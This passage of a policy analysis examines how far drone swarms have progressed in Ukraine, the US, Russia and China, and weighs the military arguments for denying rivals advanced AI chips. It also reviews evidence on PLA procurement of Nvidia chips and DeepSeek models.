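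Russia's V2U leaves more to software, which also chooses the target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a drone in a Swedish test in September 2026 selected a target and bombed it, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. That drone worked alone, while the drones at Camp Blanding worked together but had their targets chosen by a person. A swarm of the kind that worries supporters of denial would have to choose its own targets and work together in large numbers, against an enemy trying to stop it.

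Hardware may be less of an obstacle to such a swarm than software. Auterion says it has shipped more than 30,000 strike kits to support Ukraine, built on the same Skynode electronics it used in Florida. Each kit goes on an individual drone, but some might be able to run coordination software later.

### Ukraine's groups of three

The clearest case of drones coordinating in combat is Ukrainian units' use of software from the startup Swarmer against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. An officer told the Wall Street Journal that one unit had used it more than 100 times, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bomber drones, which may carry up to 25 small bombs each.

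An operator, a planner and a navigator run the group. The operator sets the search zone and watches video from the reconnaissance drone, on which the system marks targets. The operator orders the strike and can call off the mission. The software determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, its remaining battery and its bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is gone.

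This is real coordination, because what one drone does depends on the state of the others, but its scale is modest. The software was usually used with three drones. Swarmer designed it for up to 690, but had tested it successfully with only 25 and was preparing a test with 100.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* nevertheless calls swarms "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine, while RUSI said in 2026 that nobody has used them there on any meaningful scale. They differ partly because RUSI counts only groups of drones that react to new situations by themselves, which Swarmer's drones do only within narrow limits. But RUSI is also closer to the truth on scale, because a hundred missions by one unit is few in a war where Russia launches thousands of Shaheds in a month.

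RUSI thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from Ukraine's experience that swarms aren't worth much, even though Ukraine is short of soldiers and has every reason to use them if they work. The networking software has improved only recently, and swarms have uses beyond quadcopters over a front line. A single team could direct tens of long-range fixed-wing drones through a planning app, which would save a great deal of preparation. RUSI adds that Ukraine has already launched small drones from uncrewed boats and used them to destroy expensive air defences.

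These are good reasons to expect more swarming, and it may have been rare until now because the improvements are recent. Still, Ukraine has hundreds of drone companies and constant feedback from the front, so if large swarms gave a big advantage with current technology, they would probably be more common there by now.

### Chinese carriers and displays

China's best-known project is Jiutian, a ten-tonne carrier drone intended to release 100 smaller ones at high altitude. It was still in development when Scientific American described it in June 2025. A carrier like this would bring short-range drones within reach of a distant target, but their coordination after release would depend on their own software. Other countries have worked on carriers too. Besides Ukraine's boats, RUSI mentions an American ground vehicle that launched 20 drones in a project on clearing mines.

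China also showed uncrewed weapons at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The display is evidence that China has built these vehicles, but not that they can share information with each other.

*Machines in the Alleyways*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Bresnick works, cites PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, particularly in a war over Taiwan. The PLA has also issued purchasing requests for swarms. The research and the requests make it fairly clear that the PLA wants autonomous swarms, but they don't show how many drones a Chinese operator can control or what happens when somebody jams the link.

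### Which cases involve real coordination?

The table sorts the cases by what the drones did. It leaves out Jiutian, the parade, and the Saab and Thales systems because a display or an unfinished trial isn't enough to show how far swarms have got. It also leaves out the German demonstration because it's unclear what "coordinated" means there.

| Kind | Case | Drones | People in control | What the software decided |
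|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass launch | Iran against Israel, 2025 (war) | Over 100 | None after launch | How to follow a set route |
| Mass launch | Russia against Ukrainian cities, October 2025 (war) | About 5,300 in the month | Usually none after launch | How to follow a set route |
| Finishes alone | Operation Spiderweb, 2025 (war) | 117 | Remote pilots | Final aim, if the link failed |
| Finishes alone | Russia's V2U (in service) | No figure | No figure | Which target to attack |
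| Finishes alone | Swedish drone, 2026 (test) | 1 | Someone drew the map | Which target to bomb |
| Coordinates | China Lake, 2016 (test) | About 100 | No figure | Formation and some group decisions |
| Coordinates | Golden Horde, 2021 (test) | 4 bombs | No figure | Which bomb took which target |
| Coordinates | Israel in Gaza, 2021 (war) | No figure | No figure | No details |
| Coordinates | DARPA exercises (test) | Over 100 vehicles | One commander, with support staff | Which vehicle did what |
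| Coordinates | Auterion in Munich, 2025 (test) | 10 | No figure | How scouts and attackers worked together |
| Coordinates | Auterion in Hawaii (test) | 20 | No figure | No details |
| Coordinates | Camp Blanding, 2026 (test) | 3 or 4 | 1 | Navigation, spacing and final aim |
| Coordinates | Swarmer in Ukraine (in service) | Usually 3 | 3 | When each bomber attacked |
| Coordinates | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, 2026 (test) | No figure | No figure | Formation and manoeuvres |

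Nine of the 14 cases involve coordination, but only two of those nine took place in war. DefenseScoop says only that one of the two, Israel's use of a swarm against Hamas in 2021, "reportedly" happened. The other, Ukraine's use of small groups of drones, is the only well-described wartime example. Most accounts of these cases come from the armed forces that ran the drones or the companies that sell them, who have little reason to publicise failed tests.

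On this evidence, Ukraine has the most experience using coordinated drones in combat, and the United States has the best-documented tests. Russia has relied on large numbers of drones and on drones that work alone. China is the hardest to assess, because its displays and research show more about its plans than about its results. This doesn't show that China is weak, since the PLA has no obligation to publish its tests.

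Large swarms that pick their own targets are still a forecast, so nobody can yet show that they win battles. This weakens the case for denying rivals advanced AI. But the timing also helps that case, because withholding is more likely to work against a weapon that a rival is still developing than against one it already has.

### Limits in the field

Radio is still the most obvious weakness. RUSI says high-definition video links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, so a group of drones often needs an extra drone or a ground station to relay the signal. Newer transmitters reach 10 kilometres or more, and most drone attacks in Ukraine happen well within that range. RUSI also reports that better software for managing the drones' signals has made interference between them, which used to worry engineers, less of a problem.

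Swarmer limits the operator to one transmission a minute, which gives the enemy less to jam. But an order to stop could then be delayed by almost a minute, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel almost 1.2 kilometres. Swarmer's drones also cannot take evasive action when shot at.

None of these accounts gives the rate at which the software picks the wrong target, which would be the most useful number about misidentification. Swarmer's software could also misjudge damage, so that the bombers waste bombs on a wreck or leave while a vehicle still works. RUSI expects armies to keep needing good video to check the results. The gap between the counts of 41 aircraft and about a dozen after Operation Spiderweb suggests that people also find damage hard to judge.

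Weather gets even less attention. The Saab quadcopters flew over snow on the ground, which is easier than flying through falling snow. Poor visibility makes camera-based navigation and recognition worse, so results from a clear day in Florida may not carry over to a Ukrainian winter or the Taiwan Strait.

The cost of the drones themselves is becoming less of a limit. RUSI says that onboard processors, cameras and laser sensors are now cheap enough for armies to use up like ammunition. The British have still been reluctant to buy drones because they fear the drones will soon be obsolete, though RUSI argues that new software can keep old hardware useful for years. The supporting equipment may end up costing more than the drones. Less than a third of the money in the Pentagon's request is for buying the vehicles.

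Trained people are also scarce. Ukraine trained about 5,000 drone operators in the year before RUSI's analysis, a number RUSI considers small, and the British Army has several hundred. Each operator also depends on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly. Swarms ought to reduce the need for operators. Swarmer uses a crew of three for three drones, which compares well with the three to six people needed for a single first-person-view drone but hasn't reduced the need for operators by much.

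The Pentagon is creating new military job categories for autonomy, according to Vincent, and has set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare for its new command. Finding places to practise may also be a problem. Nathan Ecelbarger of the US National Drone Association, which helped run the Camp Blanding test, told DefenseScoop that restrictions and red tape prevent this kind of testing at many American bases.

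## Why would a rival's autonomous weapons justify withholding AI?

Nobody has yet shown a large swarm choosing its own targets in battle, so the military case for withholding AI rests on calculations and forecasts. Supporters make four main arguments. Cheap drones can exhaust costly defences. Weapons that don't need a radio link or a human decision can operate where others can't. A lead in general AI could become a lead in every kind of weapon. Machines may carry out orders that soldiers would refuse. These arguments concern different technologies, so they don't all justify withholding the same things.

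### Cheap drones against costly interceptors

*The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014) describes how large numbers of low-cost weapons can impose costs on an enemy by overwhelming its defences. The 2026 war with Iran is an example. An Iranian drone costs roughly $35,000 to make, according to a New York Times article republished in the Oman Observer (*How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US*, 2026). The newest interceptor for the Patriot, the US Army's standard air-defence system, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

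Suppose an attacker sends 200 such drones at a base with 120 of these interceptors. The defenders fire one at each of 120 drones, and each shot has an 80% chance of success. On average they destroy 96 drones. The other 104 get through, 24 because the interceptors missed and 80 because nobody shot at them. The attacker has spent $7 million and the defenders $468 million, about 67 times as much. The table shows what happens if the other assumptions change but the attacker still spends $7 million.

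| Defence | Drones destroyed | Drones that get through | Defenders spend ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 interceptors, one per drone, 80% success | 96 | 104 | 468 |
| The same, but 90% success | 108 | 92 | 468 |
| 120 interceptors, two per drone, 80% success | 58 | 142 | 468 |
| 400 interceptors, two per drone, 80% success | 192 | 8 | 1,560 |
| 400 interceptor drones at $2,500 each, two per drone, 80% success | 192 | 8 | 1 |

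The number of interceptors matters more than their accuracy. Even if every interceptor hit, 80 drones would get through. American protocol calls for at least two missiles per target, which makes each kill more certain but uses up the stock twice as fast. The United Arab Emirates reported interception rates above 90% early in the Iran war, according to Business Standard's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026), so 80% may be pessimistic, but the second row shows that a higher rate would make little difference.

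The spending ratio exaggerates the defenders' problem because it leaves out the value of what they are protecting. An interceptor that costs $3.9 million and works 80% of the time is worth firing at any drone that would otherwise do more than about $4.9 million of damage. Early in the war, attacks damaged a radar in Qatar worth nearly $1.1 billion.

Running out of these interceptors is a more serious worry than their cost. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States had 2,330 of them before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 in 2025, according to The News' *Iran’s drones cost a fraction of US weapons shooting them down*. At that rate, replacing the ones used would take roughly two years. Drones account for only part of the total used, because Iran was also firing ballistic missiles.

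Cheaper defences could reverse the cost ratio, as in the last row of the table. Broad Horizon, a small online publication, credits Ukrainian interceptor drones costing $1,000 to $2,500 with over 70% of Shahed kills. The 80% success rate in that row is only an assumption, and defenders still have to detect the drones in time. But the cost imbalance partly reflects what the Pentagon chose to buy. It had bought so few Coyotes, a cheaper anti-drone interceptor, that in 2023 and 2024 American troops moved them between eight bases almost daily.

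The argument from cost is a weak reason for withholding AI. Shaheds fly preset routes, so an attacker can impose these costs without advanced AI. The design is also easy to copy. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* describes the American LUCAS drone as a clone of the Shahed. Better software could make the 104 surviving drones more dangerous, for example by diverting some from targets already destroyed. But defenders use up their stocks mainly because so many drones are launched.

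### Lanchester's square law

Numbers can count for even more when the two sides shoot at each other. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described such a battle with two equations. Side A has *A* units, each of which destroys *a* enemy units per minute. Side B has *B* units, each of which destroys *b*. The losses are then

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

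Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle. A wins if this value is positive, and the two sides wear each other down to nothing if it is zero. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a bigger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

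Doubling the number of drones offsets a fourfold gap in quality. If 1,000 good drones meet 2,000 ordinary ones, each good drone has to be four times as effective as an ordinary one to draw. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), a force must be more than four times as effective to hold off an opponent twice its size.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, considers what this might mean for robotic aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* recounts an example in which 300 fighter jets meet 950 simpler drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. In the example, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones'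 is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

The drones may also cost less than the jets. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones together would cost about as much as 200 of the jets. The RAND team suggests that nine-to-one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated enemy. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American Mustang in 1945, and three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to overcome it.

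Some Chinese military writers also apply the square law to drone swarms. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarises their March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. They argue that large numbers of cheap drones could partly replace expensive precision weapons, but that this depends on controlling costs, producing drones in volume and keeping units supplied.

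The law holds only if every unit can find and shoot at any enemy and the damage builds up gradually. If each unit can fight only one opponent at a time, or units fire blindly into an area, strength rises only in proportion to numbers, so doubling them offsets only a twofold gap in unit quality.

One-way attack drones don't fit the law well either. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, notes that drones arrive in salvos, like missiles, and that defenders can intercept them. He uses equations by the naval researcher Wayne Hughes, in which the damage depends on how many weapons remain after subtracting those the defenders can stop.

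This produces a threshold. If the attacker in the earlier example sent only 100 drones, the defenders could fire at all of them and, if they had time, fire again at most of those they missed. About five would get through. Doubling the attack to 200 drones would raise that to 104, a much bigger increase than the square law suggests. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) also reports sharp boundaries between success and failure in simulations. The positions of these boundaries were hard to guess in advance and depended on the drones' abilities as well as their numbers. These results come from simplified models that nobody has yet checked against real drones in battle.

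The square law weakens the case for denial. If withholding AI keeps a rival from doubling the effectiveness of each drone, the rival can compensate with about 41% more drones, because the square of 1.41 is about 2. For a fleet of 200 drones at $35,000 each, the extra drones would cost just under $3 million. AI matters much more if drones can't find their targets at all without it, because adding more of them wouldn't help.

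### Speed and jamming in a war over Taiwan

Autonomy is more than a small improvement because an autonomous weapon can carry on without a radio link, while a remotely piloted drone may be lost once the enemy jams its link. If the weapon uses no radio signal, the enemy also can't trace one to find its operator.

Machines that choose their own targets also avoid the delay of human approval. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, list what defenders must do when a drone appears: detect it, locate it, track it, identify it, choose a weapon, fire and check the result, usually within minutes. If 20 drones arrive together and an officer takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the last approval comes after five minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres. A side that requires human approval could therefore lose to one that doesn't, even if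 its weapons are otherwise as good.

Pettyjohn and Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a tabletop exercise to study how China might use drones in a war over Taiwan. They expect China's military to launch large mixed salvos of drones and missiles, along with autonomous swarms. American plans rely on spreading forces out so that China can't destroy them in a few strikes, but with cheap, accurate drones China can afford to attack many small sites. They conclude that the United States could lose the war unless it builds up much larger stocks of better defences.

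Distance also puts American forces at a disadvantage. *Swarms over the Strait* (CNAS, 2024) found that they would need long-range, long-endurance drones, which usually cost more. China is much closer to the fighting and can use cheaper ones.

This is probably the most convincing military scenario for withholding AI, but the threat, though serious, is narrower than a general Chinese advantage in drones. Runways and fuel tanks stay in the same place, so China could attack them with drones that fly to stored coordinates. Autonomy would help more against ships and mobile launchers, particularly if jamming is heavy.

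Autonomy would also help Taiwan. An invasion fleet has to cross the strait in large ships, which make good targets. *Swarms over the Strait* advised Taiwan to build large numbers of simple drones and invest in software that could guide them onto targets in contested conditions, according to USNI News' *‘Hellscape’ Swarms Could Be as Cost Effective Taiwan Defense, Says Report* (2024). Supporters of denial can reply that the policy should therefore give Taiwan the technology and withhold it from China. If both get it, it's unclear which would gain more.

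The PLA might also choose to give its machines less freedom. The PLA Daily writers insist that people remain essential for planning and responding to surprises. McCauley notes that other Chinese military writers agree, and that this could reduce the impact of autonomous weapons. But their view could easily change if China were losing a war, so relying on it would be unwise.

### Amodei's argument from general AI

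In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei considers AI well beyond today's drone software. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that outperforms experts in most fields. He warns that such AI could direct millions or billions of armed drones, which could form an "unbeatable army". Powerful AI would control each drone locally, and an even more powerful AI would coordinate them across the world.

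Amodei also expects the geniuses to design drones that resist jamming and manoeuvre better, and to speed up manufacturing. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a workforce of 100 million, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

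This argument gives the clearest reason to withhold data-centre chips, because training and running so many AIs would take enormous computing power even if each drone carried only a small processor. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that the decisive period will probably fall within those years. He says China will eventually build its own chips, so the aim is to gain a few years. Democracies could use some of that time to develop AI more carefully.

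One objection Amodei answers is that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror whatever drones it had. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. An attacker might also gamble that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone invasion. He acknowledges that these are possibilities rather than known weaknesses, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that a country with nuclear weapons would be helpless.

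The other objection is that countries would develop defences. Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI could produce adequate defences, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. He worries that one country could gain a lasting lead, because each generation of AI can help build the next and the leader might pull further ahead.

According to ScienceBlog's report on the RAND team's work, even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. A weaker side could use cheap decoys, false radio traffic and well-timed movements to confuse a much better-equipped enemy. This makes it less likely that one side would be outsmarted at every turn, as Amodei describes, though a country that is good at hiding can still lose.

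The claim that a three-year lead would be decisive is a forecast. It holds only if very powerful AI arrives soon, the leader keeps its lead, and the leader's armed forces turn that lead into weapons before the rival catches up. Amodei supports the claim with an analogy to two armies separated by a few centuries of industrial development. AI might compress that much progress into three years, but nobody has seen it happen.

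A February 2024 CNAS report found that drones had given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because each side quickly copied the other's innovations. But much of that technology was commercial, and a secret AI model in a guarded data centre would be harder to copy.

Amodei has a commercial interest both in holding back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and in supplying AI to democratic armed forces, which his essay also favours. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has a $200 million Pentagon contract and that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, a review for the UIC Law Library, argues that Amodei treats the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. These are good reasons to check his claims against other people's work, but they don't show that he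 is wrong. Amodei also lists AI companies, including by implication his own, among the organisations that might abuse powerful AI.

### Would factories matter more than algorithms?

Even with advanced software, an army needs someone to build its drones. Davis writes that Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, can afford to make four million drones a year. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* estimates that sustained, intense combat would take tens of thousands of high-capability drones, and says American and European manufacturers can't produce even several thousand. It also predicts that swarms will be hard to scale up.

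The American armed forces might struggle to use a lead in AI even if they had one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) grants that AI is speeding up American targeting in Iran, but doubts that the military can soon transform itself by putting AI into physical autonomous systems. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes a gap in how quickly armed forces adapt, and warns that adversaries who field systems faster and produce more of them would wear down any American superiority in a long war. Scharre (2026) writes that drones and AI won't give the United States the kind of advantage that stealth and precision-guided weapons once did.

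Others think software matters most. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, calls software "the new high ground". It argues in *Offset X Evolved* (2025) that the main advantage belongs to the force that can improve its weapons and tactics overnight. Schmidt also founded a company that makes AI-guided interceptor drones, so he has an interest in this view. SCSP also counts a country's drone industry as a measure of its strength, however, so the two positions partly overlap.

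If factories are the main bottleneck, that seems to weaken the case for withholding AI, but it could also strengthen it. China is already very good at mass-producing electronics, so its drones may lack software most. Whether withholding AI works then depends on whether that software needs the chips that Washington controls.

Powerful AI would probably also improve manufacturing, as Amodei argues, but new designs still need machine tools, motors, batteries and explosives, and production lines take time to build. A lead in AI might therefore take longer to become a lead in drones than his picture of 10 million geniuses suggests, particularly for a country that starts with little drone industry.

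### Soldiers can refuse orders

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei argues that this has limited how repressive a dictator can be, and that a drone army would remove that limit. In March 2026 he warned that a single person might come to command such an army (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army*, 2026).

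Human refusal to obey orders is an unreliable protection. Soldiers and police have carried out many massacres, and a government can select loyal units or bring in troops from elsewhere. But even occasional refusals matter, because a ruler can't be sure in advance which units will obey. With drones, a small group with the right passwords could be much more confident that its orders would be followed. Designers could build the machines to reject some orders, but only if the government buying them wanted that.

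Amodei agrees that the same reasoning applies to democracies, because an elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would find an obedient drone army just as useful. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and democracies that are competitive in AI second. His main worry is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

He therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons at home as well as denying AI to rival states. His June essay calls for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically, including in law enforcement. He also wants courts or a legal review panel to hold an off switch, or the weapons themselves to be subject to legitimate oversight, or both. He still supports arming democracies with AI against foreign adversaries, and accepts that they may need autonomous weapons to defend against an invader.

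The argument from obedience therefore supports limits on every state better than it supports denial alone. Denial does have a role where a government won't accept limits, since American courts can't shut off Chinese drones. But it does nothing to limit an American or allied drone army, and it may not do much for people living under a dictatorship. Small camera drones with fairly old recognition software, used alongside ordinary police, could already do a lot of harm, so a government doesn't need a state-of-the-art swarm to intimidate protesters.

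### Does a repressive government threaten other countries?

Amodei moves rather quickly from repression inside China to a threat from China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique of his January essay, objects that a government can be autocratic without being aggressive. It also accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another, which then prepares in turn.

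China claims Taiwan and has refused to rule out taking it by force, so other countries have grounds for concern regardless of how China treats its own citizens. This is a reason to worry about the weapons China could use in a war over Taiwan, but it gives less support to the idea that China would use an AI lead to conquer the world.

The critique is stronger about the consequences of treating the rival as the problem. Amodei argues that democracies must eventually match and then surpass autocracies in military strength. Almost any American drone programme could serve that aim, including ones he would want courts to restrain. A Chinese planner could use the same argument to justify a larger Chinese programme. McCauley already expects a Chinese shift towards cheap swarms to make other countries spend more on countering them.

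## Does China's military use American chips and models?

Withholding American AI weakens China's weapons only if the PLA depends on that AI. The PLA keeps most details of its computers secret, but it advertises for suppliers. Bresnick and other researchers at CSET have collected thousands of these advertisements. The advertisements leave little doubt that PLA units want American chips and Chinese AI models trained on American chips. But nobody outside China knows how many chips the units get, and most of the evidence has little to do with drone swarms.

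### More than 9,000 requests

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. These notices describe something the PLA wants and invite companies to bid. To find them, the researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents for AI-related keywords, then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each one qualified, translate the documents into English and extract the main details. They then read a large subset themselves, referring to the original Chinese.

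The 9,000 documents cover much more than AI weapons. A document qualified if it might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or just the collection and labelling of data. The documents also cover virtual reality equipment and smart manufacturing.

The study also leaves out a lot. Classified work doesn't appear in public notices, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They saved most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, semiconductors and satellites for later reports. Those include many of the most informative documents about drones and chips, so the small number of swarms in the study isn't evidence that the PLA has little interest in them. The researchers chose not to count requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also quote the documents without citing them, because the originals are sensitive and no longer online, so the quotations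 are hard for others to check.

Most of what Probasco and colleagues describe would help the PLA with surveillance and decision-making. PLA units asked for software to pick out submarines in sonar data, calculate the orbits of satellites, and build a library of fake video and audio from material in at least ten languages. One base-security request included more than 250 drones and over 1,000 cameras, so even a large drone order isn't always for weapons. Most requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. The researchers think many were trial purchases and that the PLA may not expect much from each one.

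A few requests do concern large groups of drones. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to pass data within swarms that combine different kinds of drones, and for a control system that could use reinforcement learning to coordinate autonomous machines.

Eighty aircraft would be a lot, since Swarmer had tested its software with only 25 drones. But Probasco and colleagues don't say whether they would share information with one another. If the aircraft only took orders from a command centre, the system would be closer to air traffic control than to a swarm. At 200 miles, it would probably also need relay aircraft or satellites, which an enemy could attack.

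### Buying the chips, or using models trained on them

Although the study excluded requests for semiconductors, it concluded that relaxing American chip controls would help the PLA. Two of its researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, gave more of their evidence in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes two ways American computing power reaches the Chinese military.

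One way for China's military to get American AI technology is to buy the chips. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which American rules bar from export to China. It wanted to use them with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. McFaul and Bresnick say that PLA units published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

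Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading language model, but more than enough to run one. DeepSeek-70B has about 70 billion parameters, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can barely hold the model, and sixteen could run several copies or adapt it with extra training.

The other way China's military can use American chips is through a Chinese model trained on them. DeepSeek trained models on American chips, and PLA units have asked for its models by name. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Others wanted DeepSeek for practising cyberattacks, for propaganda, and for a command system to control a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles.

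The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for DeepSeek-based tools, and found that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA.

McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's commercial AI laboratories would slow the PLA, because as far as they know these laboratories make the country's best models. This is reasonable, but it makes denial a much bigger task. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the PLA could still use them under a ban on selling chips to the military. Washington would have to restrict China's whole AI industry, which is roughly what it has tried to do since 2022.

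It is also unclear how much the PLA would lose. With fewer chips, DeepSeek would presumably have produced a weaker model, or the same one later. The difference matters more for planning a cyberattack than for translating documents, which older models already do well. Chinese developers may also be relying less on American chips. Zhipu, which developed GLM 4.7, reportedly now trains its models on Huawei chips.

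### Evidence that somebody delivered

A request shows what a military unit wanted when it published the notice. The supplier may not have found the chips, or the unit may have cancelled the project. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which proposals produced anything that worked.

Contract awards are better evidence, because they at least show that the PLA chose a supplier. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related awards. The leading suppliers were still mostly organisations that have long served the Chinese military. But according to CSET's summary, nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers analysed reported no state ownership, and these companies won 764 contracts. This supports the claim that the PLA benefits from China's civilian AI industry, but it doesn't show that the products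 contained American chips.

Patents are better evidence of actual use, since applicants often name the hardware they worked with. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It found 35 patent applications mentioning Nvidia's A100 that were filed over two years by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI-related patents that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

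Nvidia was ahead by more than two to one, but these figures count documents, and one patent might involve a single borrowed chip. Reuters also couldn't tell when the chips had reached China. The A100 was legal to export there until September 2022, so some of the researchers may have been using chips imported before then.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s from a little-known Chinese supplier in October 2026 for about $123,000, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). Nvidia released the H200 after the 2022 controls, so the chips can't have come from stock that predates them. The university has been on the American Entity List since 2001, and officials normally refuse licences to sell it such chips.

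Chinese law requires public bodies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, so an announced award is stronger evidence than a request. But the chips were for the university's management school, which is unlikely to develop weapons. The table gives the best-documented cases.

| Date | Who | American chips | Stated purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A PLA unit | Rented V100s or A100s | None reported | Request |
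| May 2025 | A PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | Request |
| June 2025 | PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering | A100s | Training software to detect targets in remote-sensing images | Patent |
| July 2025 | A PLA buyer | A server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | Request |
| January 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school | Two rentals of eight H200s | Fine-tuning models and reinforcement learning | Contracts |
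| April 2026 | Beihang University | 4 A800s | None reported | Purchase |
| October 2026 | Northwestern Polytechnical's management school | 2 H200s | None reported | Purchase |

The contracts and purchases are all from universities with military ties, and PLA units appear only in requests. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also uses Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities. The public record doesn't include a confirmed delivery to a combat unit, though it would be surprising if universities could get these chips and the PLA couldn't.

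The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, reached a firmer conclusion in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the Commission found China is trying to evade export controls to get chips for its planned AI-enabled warfare. A Taiwanese news article, 吳's *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (2026), adds that PLA-linked units sought Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. The Commission seems to rely on the same sort of procurement records as CSET, so its agreement adds less evidence than an independent source would.

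### Nvidia's counter-claim

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. He also said that small quantities of second-hand chips don't enable anything new, and that using restricted chips for military purposes without Nvidia's support would be a "nonstarter".

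Huang's claim about trust is wrong if it means that no part of the PLA would use an American chip, because PLA units have asked for Nvidia chips by model number. But he may well be right about weapons in service. A chip that failed or had been tampered with would do far more harm in a missile unit at the start of a war than in a research laboratory, where it would stop an experiment. None of the uses in the table involves putting a data-centre chip into a deployed weapon.

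Other evidence also supports Nvidia's position. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the documents require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, and contractors have reason to make the claim because Beijing is pressing companies to buy Chinese. Still, American chips are probably becoming less acceptable to the PLA.

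Whether China needs American chips depends on how many chips the PLA uses. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. If PLA units placed a thousand orders as large as the one for sixteen H100s, which is probably more than they have published, they would need 16,000 chips, or about 2% of Huawei's output. If each H100 took three Huawei chips to replace, they would need 48,000, or about 6%. Beijing could supply that many by giving the military priority. This supports Rizzo's claim, at least for work that appears in public requests, though classified projects could need many more chips.

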